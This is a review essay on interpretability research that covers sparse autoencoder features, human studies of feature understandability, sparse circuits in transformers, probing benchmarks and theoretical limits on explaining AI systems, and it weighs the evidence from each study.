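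The match rate is high partly because most features are easy. The two kinds of SAE in the test had average explanation scores of about 0.92. If a person and a model were each right 92% of the time and made unrelated mistakes, they would match in about 85% of cases. A match rate of 97% suggests that they also tend to make mistakes on the same texts, which is better evidence that the model can stand in for a person.

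The correlation tests whether the same features are hard for people and for the model. A value of 0.74 means the two sets of scores share about 55% of their variation, so an automated score is a rough guide to whether people will understand any particular feature. Jin and colleagues also repeated the scoring with GPT-5, whose scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 with those of GPT-5-mini, so the result doesn't depend much on which of these two models does the judging. This agreement doesn't add evidence about people, because closely related models may make the same mistakes.

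A high score also doesn't show how much of a concept a feature covers. The description comes from texts that activate the feature, and many of the new texts in a typical test are unrelated to it. Someone can score well by recognizing clear cases and rejecting irrelevant ones, without ever seeing a text that fits the description but doesn't activate the feature.

### Features that miss cases they should cover

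*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures a feature's sensitivity, which is the probability that the feature is active on texts similar to those already known to activate it. Even if a feature is active only on harmful requests, its inactivity doesn't show that a text is harmless unless the feature is active on nearly all harmful requests.

Their procedure has four steps:

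1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature, including the 10 that activate it most.
2. Give them to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for 10 new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the original network and the SAE.
4. Calculate the fraction that activate the feature.

Tian and colleagues left out the usual step of describing the feature in words because, if a description is too broad, the new texts may fail to activate a good feature. In early trials, adding automated descriptions did make the new texts less likely to activate the feature, and the researchers thought some descriptions were too general. A person relying on those descriptions would presumably have made the same mistake.

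They first tested an SAE with about a million features and an L0 of 107, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Most features had high sensitivity. But among 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 were active on no more than a fifth. Across all tested features, the correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24. Some of the mismatch came from the explanation scores, because many sensitive features with low scores looked interpretable when the researchers inspected them.

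A low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written unsuitable texts. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with examples that activated a feature. The raters, who included at least one of the authors, didn't know where each text came from.

| Text | Number | Raters' judgments |
|---|---|---|
| New text that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the examples |
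| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
| New text written for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

Raters called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. The texts seemed to fit the feature almost as well as real examples did, so a person who had learned the feature from its examples would have expected it to be active on them. This is one of the few human tests that bear on what a reader can conclude when a feature is inactive. Feature absorption produces the same kind of failure, but Tian and colleagues' method can find failures with any cause.

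Features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so a feature at the larger size would miss about one suitable text in seven on average. Sensitivity fell in all seven types of SAE tested, including Matryoshka SAEs, even though their nested dictionaries are designed to reduce absorption.

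These averages cover only a minority of the features in the largest dictionaries. To be included, a feature had to have at least 15 examples in two million tokens, and at least 90% of its examples had to still activate it after being cut to about 21 tokens. These requirements excluded 51% of features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger one. Rare features, and features that depend on a long passage, may be more or less sensitive than those included.

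### Choosing between photographs

Colin and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments with people, using a task from Borowski and colleagues. Participants saw examples that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then chose which of two new photographs strongly activates it. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Colin and colleagues report three online experiments. They recruited 481 people, of whom 392 passed checks on attention, practice questions and completion time. Each participant answered 40 questions, all about either single units or elements of a learned dictionary. The experiments used 80 units from various layers of each of two networks that classify photographs, ResNet50 and VGG16.

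To find a dictionary element to compare with each unit, the researchers took the following steps:

1. Take the 300 photographs that most strongly activate the unit.
2. Record the activations of the unit's whole layer for those photographs.
3. Use non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to describe these activations as sums of ten patterns, with no negative values.
4. Keep the pattern that is most often the strongest across the 300 photographs.

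Participants who saw dictionary elements did better in every experiment, and each difference was statistically significant.

| Experiment | Network | Single units | Dictionary elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, with matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If people guessed whenever they didn't see the common pattern, their accuracy in Experiment II implies that they saw it in 52% of questions about single units and 70% of questions about dictionary elements. The advantage of dictionary elements grew in deeper layers, where networks tend to represent objects rather than simple edges and textures. Accuracy for dictionary elements rose with depth in both networks (r = 0.35 and 0.38), while the rise for single units was weaker and not statistically significant.

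To check whether the dictionary elements were relevant to what the network does, as well as easy to recognize, Colin and colleagues estimated how sensitive the network's decision was to each one. The elements mattered about as much as the matching units in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16.

The choice of elements still favours the dictionary. Suppose a unit responds to cats and cars, and NMF separates these into two patterns. People who see the unit have to make sense of both, while people who see the dictionary element get only the more common one. The comparison shows that the unit contains a part that is easier to recognize, but not that people would understand the unit, or the layer, better if they had to learn all ten patterns.

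### The semantic confound

Participants can also choose the right photograph without noticing the pattern that activates a unit. If a unit responds to fish scales, the photographs that activate it most will show fish, and those that activate it least might show dogs. A participant can then pick the right new photograph just because it shows a fish. In one of Colin and colleagues' examples, it is easier to tell that the pattern has nothing to do with monkeys than to identify it.

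They call this a semantic confound and controlled for it in Experiments II and III. The researchers looked for weakly activating photographs with the same category labels as the nine strongly activating ones. If there weren't enough, they used a broader category from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, and repeated this up to four times. They found matches for all but one unit, which they excluded.

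The control should have made the task harder if participants in Experiment I had relied mainly on categories. Accuracy for units fell from 78.8% to 76.2%, but accuracy for dictionary elements rose from 83.5% to 85.1%. Both changes are small, and the two experiments had different participants. Still, the dictionary's advantage grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so easy contrasts between categories don't seem to explain that advantage.

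Colin and colleagues inspected the questions and concluded that this control only partly solved the problem. After four steps up the hierarchy, the matching category can be so broad that the two groups of photographs still look like different kinds of thing. The growing advantage in deeper layers is particularly hard to interpret, because the dictionary may be separating visual patterns that units mix together, or its elements may simply match familiar categories better.

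A person who answers correctly by relying on a category, such as fish, has learned something about when the unit is active but may be wrong about why. If the unit actually responds to the pattern of scales, someone who thinks it detects fish would wrongly predict activity for a smooth-skinned eel and none for a tiled roof that looks like scales. Researchers could test for this mistake with photographs that show the category without the pattern, or the pattern without the category. They could also cover the scales in a photograph and ask participants whether the unit would still be active.

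People did about equally well with single units from ResNet50 and VGG16, but significantly better with ResNet50's dictionary elements than with VGG16's. Colin and colleagues think this is because ResNet50 has more superposition, which hides understandable patterns from anyone who looks at one unit at a time. Their evidence is that ResNet50's dictionary elements are spread over more units, with an average Hoyer's index of 0.40 compared with 0.45 for VGG16. This explanation is plausible, but two networks are too few to establish it.

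### A small study of vision SAEs

Colin and colleagues chose NMF over SAEs because it is more stable, and because an SAE can learn directions with negative values that can't occur in activations after ReLU. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026), Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues tested SAEs for image networks. To score a feature automatically, they divide each image into 16 patches and have one model caption each patch. A language model then receives the captions and the feature's activations for five images, describes what the feature responds to, and predicts its activations for ten more. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

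They compared this procedure with people on two features from an SAE trained on bird photographs, one for tree branches and one for water. Participants saw the photographs instead of captions. They studied five images per feature, with the activations printed on the patches, and wrote down what the feature seemed to respond to. They then marked every patch of ten new images as low, medium or high. This is harder than choosing between two photographs taken from the extremes, because participants had to predict where the feature was active and how strongly.

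The average participant scored 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Most people named the right concept but found it harder to predict the activations, so knowing a feature's name evidently doesn't tell a reader everything about when it will be active. One participant wrote that they could tell low from medium activation for water, but not medium from high.

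Over 14 images, the correlation between the model's scores and people's scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be slight or very strong. Six other images did not activate the feature, so the score was undefined for them. Only 7 of the 16 participants marked all or almost all of these six correctly.

The study began with 21 participants, and the researchers removed the five whose descriptions were missing or too vague. This was reasonable for checking the automated score, but some of those five may not have understood the features, so the averages probably overestimate how well people understand the features. Both features were among the most active in the SAE and had everyday names. The language model did better than the participants, so using it to measure human understanding could be misleading, because a feature could be clear to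 the model and much less clear to people.

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared seven automated measures. Two of these, their own score and the monosemanticity score, were designed to measure interpretability. The monosemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. The two scores gave conflicting results on whether an SAE helped. For the last layer of an image network called DINO, Chiaburu's score was higher for SAE features (0.35) than for the original units (0.28), but the monosemanticity score was lower (0.050 against 0.060).

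Part of this disagreement may come from the formula for the monosemanticity score. Chiaburu and colleagues define the score as the sum of the weighted similarities divided by the number of all image pairs, including pairs of images that don't activate the feature. A feature that is fully active for 1% of images, all of them identical, would score about 0.01² = 0.0001. The formula therefore penalizes features for being rarely active, which is what a sparse code is meant to make them. Their conclusion that no single automated measure is enough still seems right, but low monosemanticity scores are poor evidence that sparse features are hard to understand.

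### Changing only sparsity or only independence

None of these experiments gave people two codes that differed only in sparsity or only in independence. Colin and colleagues came closest to a large, controlled comparison, but they compared single units with a dictionary learned by NMF, which tends to produce sparse codes even without an explicit sparsity penalty. They learned a separate dictionary of ten elements for each unit and didn't compare sparser and denser versions. Their result supports using a learned dictionary but doesn't show whether people would have done better with a sparser one.

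Tian and colleagues came closer with an automated comparison of SAEs that had the same number of features but L0 values from about 20 to 200. Features from the sparser SAEs were slightly less sensitive, even after the researchers allowed for how often each feature was active. Average sensitivity varied by only about 0.02 at each of the two dictionary sizes, but the result goes against the idea that a lower L0 makes a code more trustworthy to read. It also fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that SAEs learn mixed features when L0 is too low.

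Chiaburu and colleagues' three types of SAE differed far more in sparsity, though all had 12,288 features. The table shows each type's automated score, averaged over three image networks and three sets of photographs.

| Type of SAE | Share of features active | Active features per patch | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with an L1 penalty | 50% | about 6,100 | 0.26 |
| TopK, which keeps a fixed number active | 20% | about 2,400 | 0.08 |
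| Matching pursuit, which adds features one at a time | 0.8% | 100 | 0.35 |

The sparsest code scored highest, but the densest came second, so these figures don't show that scores rise steadily with sparsity. The types also differ in how they find the active features, which could matter more than how many there are. A code with 6,100 active features is hardly sparse, since the original networks represented each patch with only 384 or 768 numbers.

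The closest automated test of whether independence helps comes from Jin and colleagues, who compared SAEs with the same L0 but different amounts of overlap between features. They measured overlap as the average cosine similarity between each feature and its most similar neighbour in the dictionary. This average was 0.33 for a standard SAE and 0.10 for their own method, but the automated judge predicted individual features equally well in both, with an explanation score of 0.931.

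However, overlapping directions differ from statistically dependent factors, and explanation scores test features one at a time. If independence helps mainly when people have to combine several features, these scores couldn't detect the benefit. In the experiments with image sliders, people used several coordinates together and did better when each slider controlled one true factor, but those codes weren't sparse.

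Sparsity would be hard to test on its own because training two SAEs with different L0 values changes what their features mean as well as how many are active. Researchers could instead keep one dictionary and show some participants the five strongest features and others the strongest fifty. This would vary the number of features a person reads without changing what the features mean, although the shorter explanation would also contain less information. To test independence, researchers could build two artificial datasets from the same factors, correlated in one and uncorrelated in the other, and ask people to predict the output of a model trained on each.

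### Using features to correct a model

Intrusion tests, ratings and choices between photographs all measure whether a feature's examples are coherent. A person could do well on all of them and still be unable to predict the network's output. Even the participants who predicted activations for branches and water were predicting the SAE's code, not the decision of a network that used it. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, these are human-grounded evaluations, which use simplified tasks. There is much less evidence from real tasks.

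Marks and colleagues provide an exception. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could succeed by detecting gender, and nothing in the data showed that this was wrong. The researchers found the sparse features that most affected its decisions, and a person read examples of text that activated each feature and judged whether the feature was relevant to the task. The researchers removed one feature that responded to words about women in biographies and made words such as "husband" more likely, and kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN".

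They then tested the classifier on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answers matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. Male nurses are one of four groups in the data, and the last column gives the accuracy for the group the classifier did worst on.

| Version of the classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
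|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Without features a person judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, after retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Without neurons selected using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Without features selected using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features that a person judged irrelevant raised the classifier's accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5%. Selecting features automatically using balanced data gave the same overall accuracy but improved accuracy less for the worst group. The person's judgment was therefore at least as useful as balanced data, which is often unavailable in practice. After retraining, the corrected classifier performed about as well as one that had never learned the shortcut.

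The comparison with neurons is less direct, because Marks and colleagues couldn't work out what the neurons responded to and so didn't ask a person to choose which ones to remove. They selected neurons using the balanced data instead, which they regarded as an unfair advantage, and the result was still much worse than removing features. This suggests that features are better to remove than neurons, as well as easier to interpret.

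The task suited the method. Gender is easy to recognize, and raters had scored the features that most affected this classifier at 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random features. Most importantly, the person could judge each feature separately, because deciding whether a feature concerns gender doesn't require knowing how it interacts with others. People would need that knowledge to predict the classifier's answer for a particular biography, but none of these experiments asked them to do so. The test also doesn't show how consistently different people would choose which features to remove.

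## From understandable parts to understanding a network

Predicting what a network will do from a dictionary of its features is hard mainly because the features could interact in so many ways. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) cites an average reading speed of 238 words per minute. At that speed, a person could read a ten-word label for each of the 25,000 features in the GPT-2 dictionary in about 18 hours. Reading ten words about each of the 312 million pairs of features would take about 25 years without a break. Most pairs probably don't interact, but the dictionary doesn't show which ones do. It also covers only one layer, so it doesn't explain how the network computes the features or what later layers do with them.

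Researchers can trace these connections by looking for circuits, which are the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. But circuits made of dictionary features can be very large. Those that Marks and colleagues built need thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behavior, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). A later method by Ameisen and colleagues produces clean circuits, but only for one prompt at a time.

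### Networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits smaller by training networks with few connections. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. At the start of training they kept all the weights, then gradually lowered the fraction to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

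They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. In one task, it has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes, called a circuit, that could still do the task when all the other nodes stayed at their average activation. (A node is a unit or one of the other individual numbers that pass between parts of the network.) The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance, which shows that the network depended on them.

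The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works in two steps:

1. Two units in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head, which copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second. That value determines which closing mark the network predicts.

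Twelve nodes are too many to keep in mind at once, but the circuit is easy to follow because each step involves only a few of them.

Another circuit predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and predicts two if the average is high enough. Suppose the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. A nested list with two opening brackets then averages 0.2 after 10 tokens but only 0.05 after 40, which is lower than the 0.1 for a simple list with one opening bracket after 10 tokens. The network should therefore make mistakes on long nested lists, and Gao and colleagues found that it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. An unmatched bracket in a comment also caused errors in the sparse network, as the researchers had expected.

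These predictions are better evidence of understanding than a coherence rating, because the researchers used the circuit to work out how the network would fail on a new kind of input. However, the same researchers had analyzed the circuit, which took one researcher about a day. They interpreted only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and were less certain about the third, which tracks whether a variable contains a set or a string. At one circuit per day and 250 working days per year, one researcher would need 40 years to cover 10,000 behaviors.

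Finding these circuits also depended on knowing the task. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and components that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues thought someone might be able to work out the quotation-mark circuit without being told its task, but probably not the bracket circuit.

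The sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones with the same ability. Removing more weights from a network of a given size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger networks did better on both, but the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect to train a frontier model this way.

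They hope instead to use sparse networks to study ordinary ones. In a preliminary test, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary four-layer network and learned to translate between the activations of the two. They changed the sparse network's activation for a double quotation mark to one for a single mark, then translated that change into the ordinary network's activations. The ordinary network became much more likely to predict a single mark. A similar change on another task had a smaller effect.

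### Grouping units into chunks

A person would also have less to consider if many units could be treated as one item. In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), the researchers borrow this idea from the psychology of chunks. They propose that the activity of a trained network contains recurring patterns that reflect regularities in its data, and they describe three ways to find them:

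- In a small network, an algorithm replaces each unit's activation with the number of the nearest cluster of values. The state of the network becomes a string of digits, and the algorithm merges strings that often follow each other, much as Miller's participants regrouped binary digits.
- If researchers know which concept they want, they average the network's activations over many occurrences of it and keep the units that vary little. A new vector counts as an example of the concept if those units are close enough to their averages.
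- Without labels, an algorithm learns a dictionary of patterns by matching each vector to the most similar one. Describing a vector by its best match amounts to an L0 of 1.

In a small network trained on sequences of letters, the strings of digits identified every input letter in the test data. In Llama 3 8B, the averages for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" predicted where those words occurred better than individual SAE features did. Setting the relevant units to one of these averages made the model write about that topic. Wu and colleagues also applied the averaging method to something more abstract, the shared structure of 20 stories in which someone visits a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. The resulting pattern appeared in new stories with the same structure but not in stories without it.

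The comparison with SAEs favors chunks because it compares a pattern across many units with single SAE features, and an SAE may split "cheese" across several features. The model also has a separate pattern for "cheesecake". If every combination needs its own chunk, a reader loses the main advantage of independent features.

These patterns recur in the network but may mean nothing to a reader, unlike Miller's chunks, which are familiar to the person who uses them. Using the patterns to predict when a word occurs, or to change what the model writes, doesn't show that people find them easier to understand. A person would still need a label for each pattern, and the label could be wrong or too broad.

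Wu and colleagues also compared a small network before and after training. After training, its activity contained a greater variety of chunks, about as many as there were words in the training data. Ratings and explanation scores for SAE features need the same control, because an untrained network's activations still depend on its input, even though its weights are random. A dictionary trained on those activations might therefore contain neat features for particular words. If these scored as well as features from a trained network, high scores would reflect patterns in the text rather than what the network had learned.

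### Using dictionaries for real tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim ranked tests with real people and real tasks highest. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a real task, but mostly without human participants. They tested whether SAE features improve probes, which are classifiers like the one Chanin and colleagues trained to recognize first letters.

They collected 113 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each set, they found the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a probe on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods that used the original activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B.

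A researcher who tries several methods would normally keep whichever does best on a separate validation set. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with and without SAE probes among the options, then tested the selected methods on new data. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions, where learning from a few meaningful features might be easier than learning from thousands of activations.

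| Condition | What the researchers varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped at random | No average gain |
| Changed inputs | For example, text in another language | Often worse than a standard probe |

Probes performed better when the SAE had a higher L0 and when each probe used more features. Sparser codes were therefore less useful for this task, though they may be easier for people to understand.

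Kantamneni and colleagues also tried SAEs in uses where inspection should help, such as finding misleading shortcuts and errors in the data. SAEs looked promising at first, but simpler methods gave similar results. This weakens one reply that defenders of SAEs could make, which is that probe performance is the wrong test. They could point out that a standard probe can use information that the dictionary loses, whether or not people can read its inputs, and that slightly worse performance might be acceptable for a probe that people can inspect.

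They acknowledge that SAEs may be useful elsewhere, and they cite the corrected profession classifier as one of a few successes. But they say each success concerns a single case, and some had weak baselines. Another possible defense is that probing starts with a property someone has already labelled, while a dictionary might reveal properties nobody thought to look for. The probing results don't settle whether it does.

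Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this more exploratory use by building a tool for examining a model that sorts news articles into world news, sports, business, and science and technology. The dictionary had 6,144 features, eight of which were active for each token. Five PhD students who worked on interpretability each spent 30 minutes exploring the model. They would have had only 0.3 seconds per feature to look at them all, so the tool ranked the features. A user could, for example, find the features most associated with science articles that the model had mistaken for business.

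The participants found the tool easy to use, giving it an average usability score of 79 out of 100. But it showed features one at a time, and most participants wanted to see every feature that was active for a given text. Three also wanted to find groups of related features or features that often activate together. They needed this even though only eight features were active per token, because an article contains many tokens and the model makes one decision about the whole article.

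Some participants also doubted the dictionary's quality because they couldn't interpret certain features or reproduce their behavior on test sentences. A feature's label can also mislead. Kerrigan and colleagues describe a feature that activated most strongly for nuclear weapons and more weakly for international conflict in general. Someone who named it after its strongest examples would be surprised to find it active in a story about sending troops abroad.

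Kerrigan and colleagues didn't compare their tool with another method or score the participants' conclusions, so the study shows what experienced readers want from a dictionary but not how well they understood the model. It also provides little evidence about professional users, since it had only five participants and all were students.

### A limit on complete explanations

A better tool could show groups of features, but Suzuki and Wang argue that no tool can explain a capable AI system both briefly and completely. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate the AI's output probabilities to any precision. They prove that four conditions can't all hold: the task is complex, the AI performs it well, the explanation is short enough to understand, and the explanation is completely faithful.

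Their measure of complexity is C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that can produce the answer y when given the question x. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the AI assigns to that answer. Measuring everything in bits and leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic term, the result is

length of explanation + log₂(1/Q(y|x)) ≥ C(y|x).

A computer can reconstruct the AI's probabilities from the explanation and use them to encode the answer y in about log₂(1/Q(y|x)) bits. The explanation and the encoded answer together specify y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest description of y. If y is complex and the AI considers it likely, the encoded answer is short, so the explanation has to be long.

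The length of the explanation depends on the answer. Suppose C(y|x) is 10,000 bits and the AI's probabilities can encode y in 2,000. The explanation then needs about 8,000 bits, or roughly 1,100 characters, which fits on one page. A program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x) can't be much larger than the answer. For a single question, the theorem therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the answer, and for a yes-or-no classifier it requires almost no explanation.

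Applying the same argument to many questions at once could give a much larger minimum for an explanation of the whole system. Nobody can say how large, because there is no general way to compute C. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge this problem and treat the claim that real tasks are complex as a hypothesis, though a plausible one given how long it took to build programs that write well.

Their figures on reading are easier to apply. A small language model with a billion weights contains 16 billion bits, and a person reading continuously could get through about 4 billion bits a year. A network's code and weights are already a completely faithful explanation of it, but reading this model's weights would take four years, and the reader would still not understand the model.

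The theorem doesn't rule out useful explanations that are incomplete, like the GPT-2 dictionary. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only what matters for a given use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, likewise argue that the right level of precision depends on the purpose. Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires more detail than influencing what it writes.

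### Concepts that people lack

Even a short explanation would fail if it relied on concepts the reader didn't have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish machine concepts that people could learn with some effort from alien concepts, which can't be translated into human terms. If networks depend heavily on alien concepts, even a perfect dictionary would contain many features that nobody could label.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism is the hope that people can understand everything important to the behavior of a suitable kind of artificial intelligence (the strong form), or at least most of it (the weak form). Both forms allow people plenty of time, well-made explanations, and aids such as external memory, so the limits of working memory don't refute them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability research can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true. They offer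 no argument that it is, and they leave the exact definitions to future work.

They do suggest an analogy with computers. One general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps one sufficiently general intelligence can understand any other. But a person with enough time and paper could simulate a neural network by doing all its arithmetic, and would learn little from it. The analogy would need a definition of understanding that requires more than simulation. Gao and colleagues are less optimistic, and accept that advanced language models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

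The best evidence for optimism comes from chess. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes a study in which Schut and colleagues extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters. So at least some concepts that people lack are learnable. However, Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that could be taught, and all four grandmasters had won world titles, so the result doesn't show what fraction of AlphaZero's concepts are learnable or whether ordinary players could learn them.

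Hewitt and colleagues propose giving such concepts new names. Familiar words can mislead, because a unit that researchers call a "sentiment neuron" may not track what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind readers that the concept is unfamiliar. It could also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". Hewitt and colleagues prefer new words to long descriptions in existing words, which they say are too cumbersome to combine.

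With practice, a new word could become a single chunk. But a dictionary with a million features would contain far more new words than anyone could learn, so somebody would have to choose the important ones.

To show that the idea is practical, Hewitt and colleagues taught a language model new words by learning a vector for each, without changing the model's weights. One word controlled the length of the model's responses, and another made them more varied. People use these words to communicate human concepts to a machine, so the experiment doesn't test whether people can learn a machine's concepts.

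Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that a complete map of a network's features and circuits would be enough to understand it. Biologists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still don't adequately understand how that system works. Artificial networks are easier to study, however. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can measure every activation exactly, change any of them, and repeat an experiment perfectly.

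### Letting another AI read the features

People might not need to read a large dictionary if an AI assistant could read it for them. Gao and colleagues expect the circuits behind complex behavior to be so large that researchers may have to rely on automated interpretation.

Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a small scale, using three SAE probes that did badly on changed inputs. One language model described the eight main features for each probe, and another ranked the features by how relevant their descriptions seemed. For a probe that detects the phrase "living room", the second model ranked a feature for living rooms first and one for materials in scientific experiments last.

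Keeping only the top-ranked feature improved two of the probes, by 0.024 and 0.052, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the third, which identifies politicians, the paper reports an increase of 0.077 but concludes that the probe needed all eight features. That conclusion makes sense only if performance fell, in which case relying on the assistant's reading of the features improved two probes and worsened the third.

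An assistant can search millions of features and remember which ones interact, so a person has much less to read and remember. But it doesn't increase the number of interacting variables a person can consider at once. Suppose a decision depends on five features that all affect each other. The assistant can describe all five, and the reader will face the same difficulty as Halford's participants. It can also merge some of them into a simpler idea, but then the reader may not know what is missing.

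The reader then has to judge whether the assistant's account is right, and can do so by using it to predict what the network will do with a new input and then running the network, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. This doesn't require trusting the assistant, but it tests only the cases someone thinks of. An experiment could also use this method by giving some people the assistant's account, showing others only examples of the network's behavior, and asking both groups to predict its output on the same new inputs.
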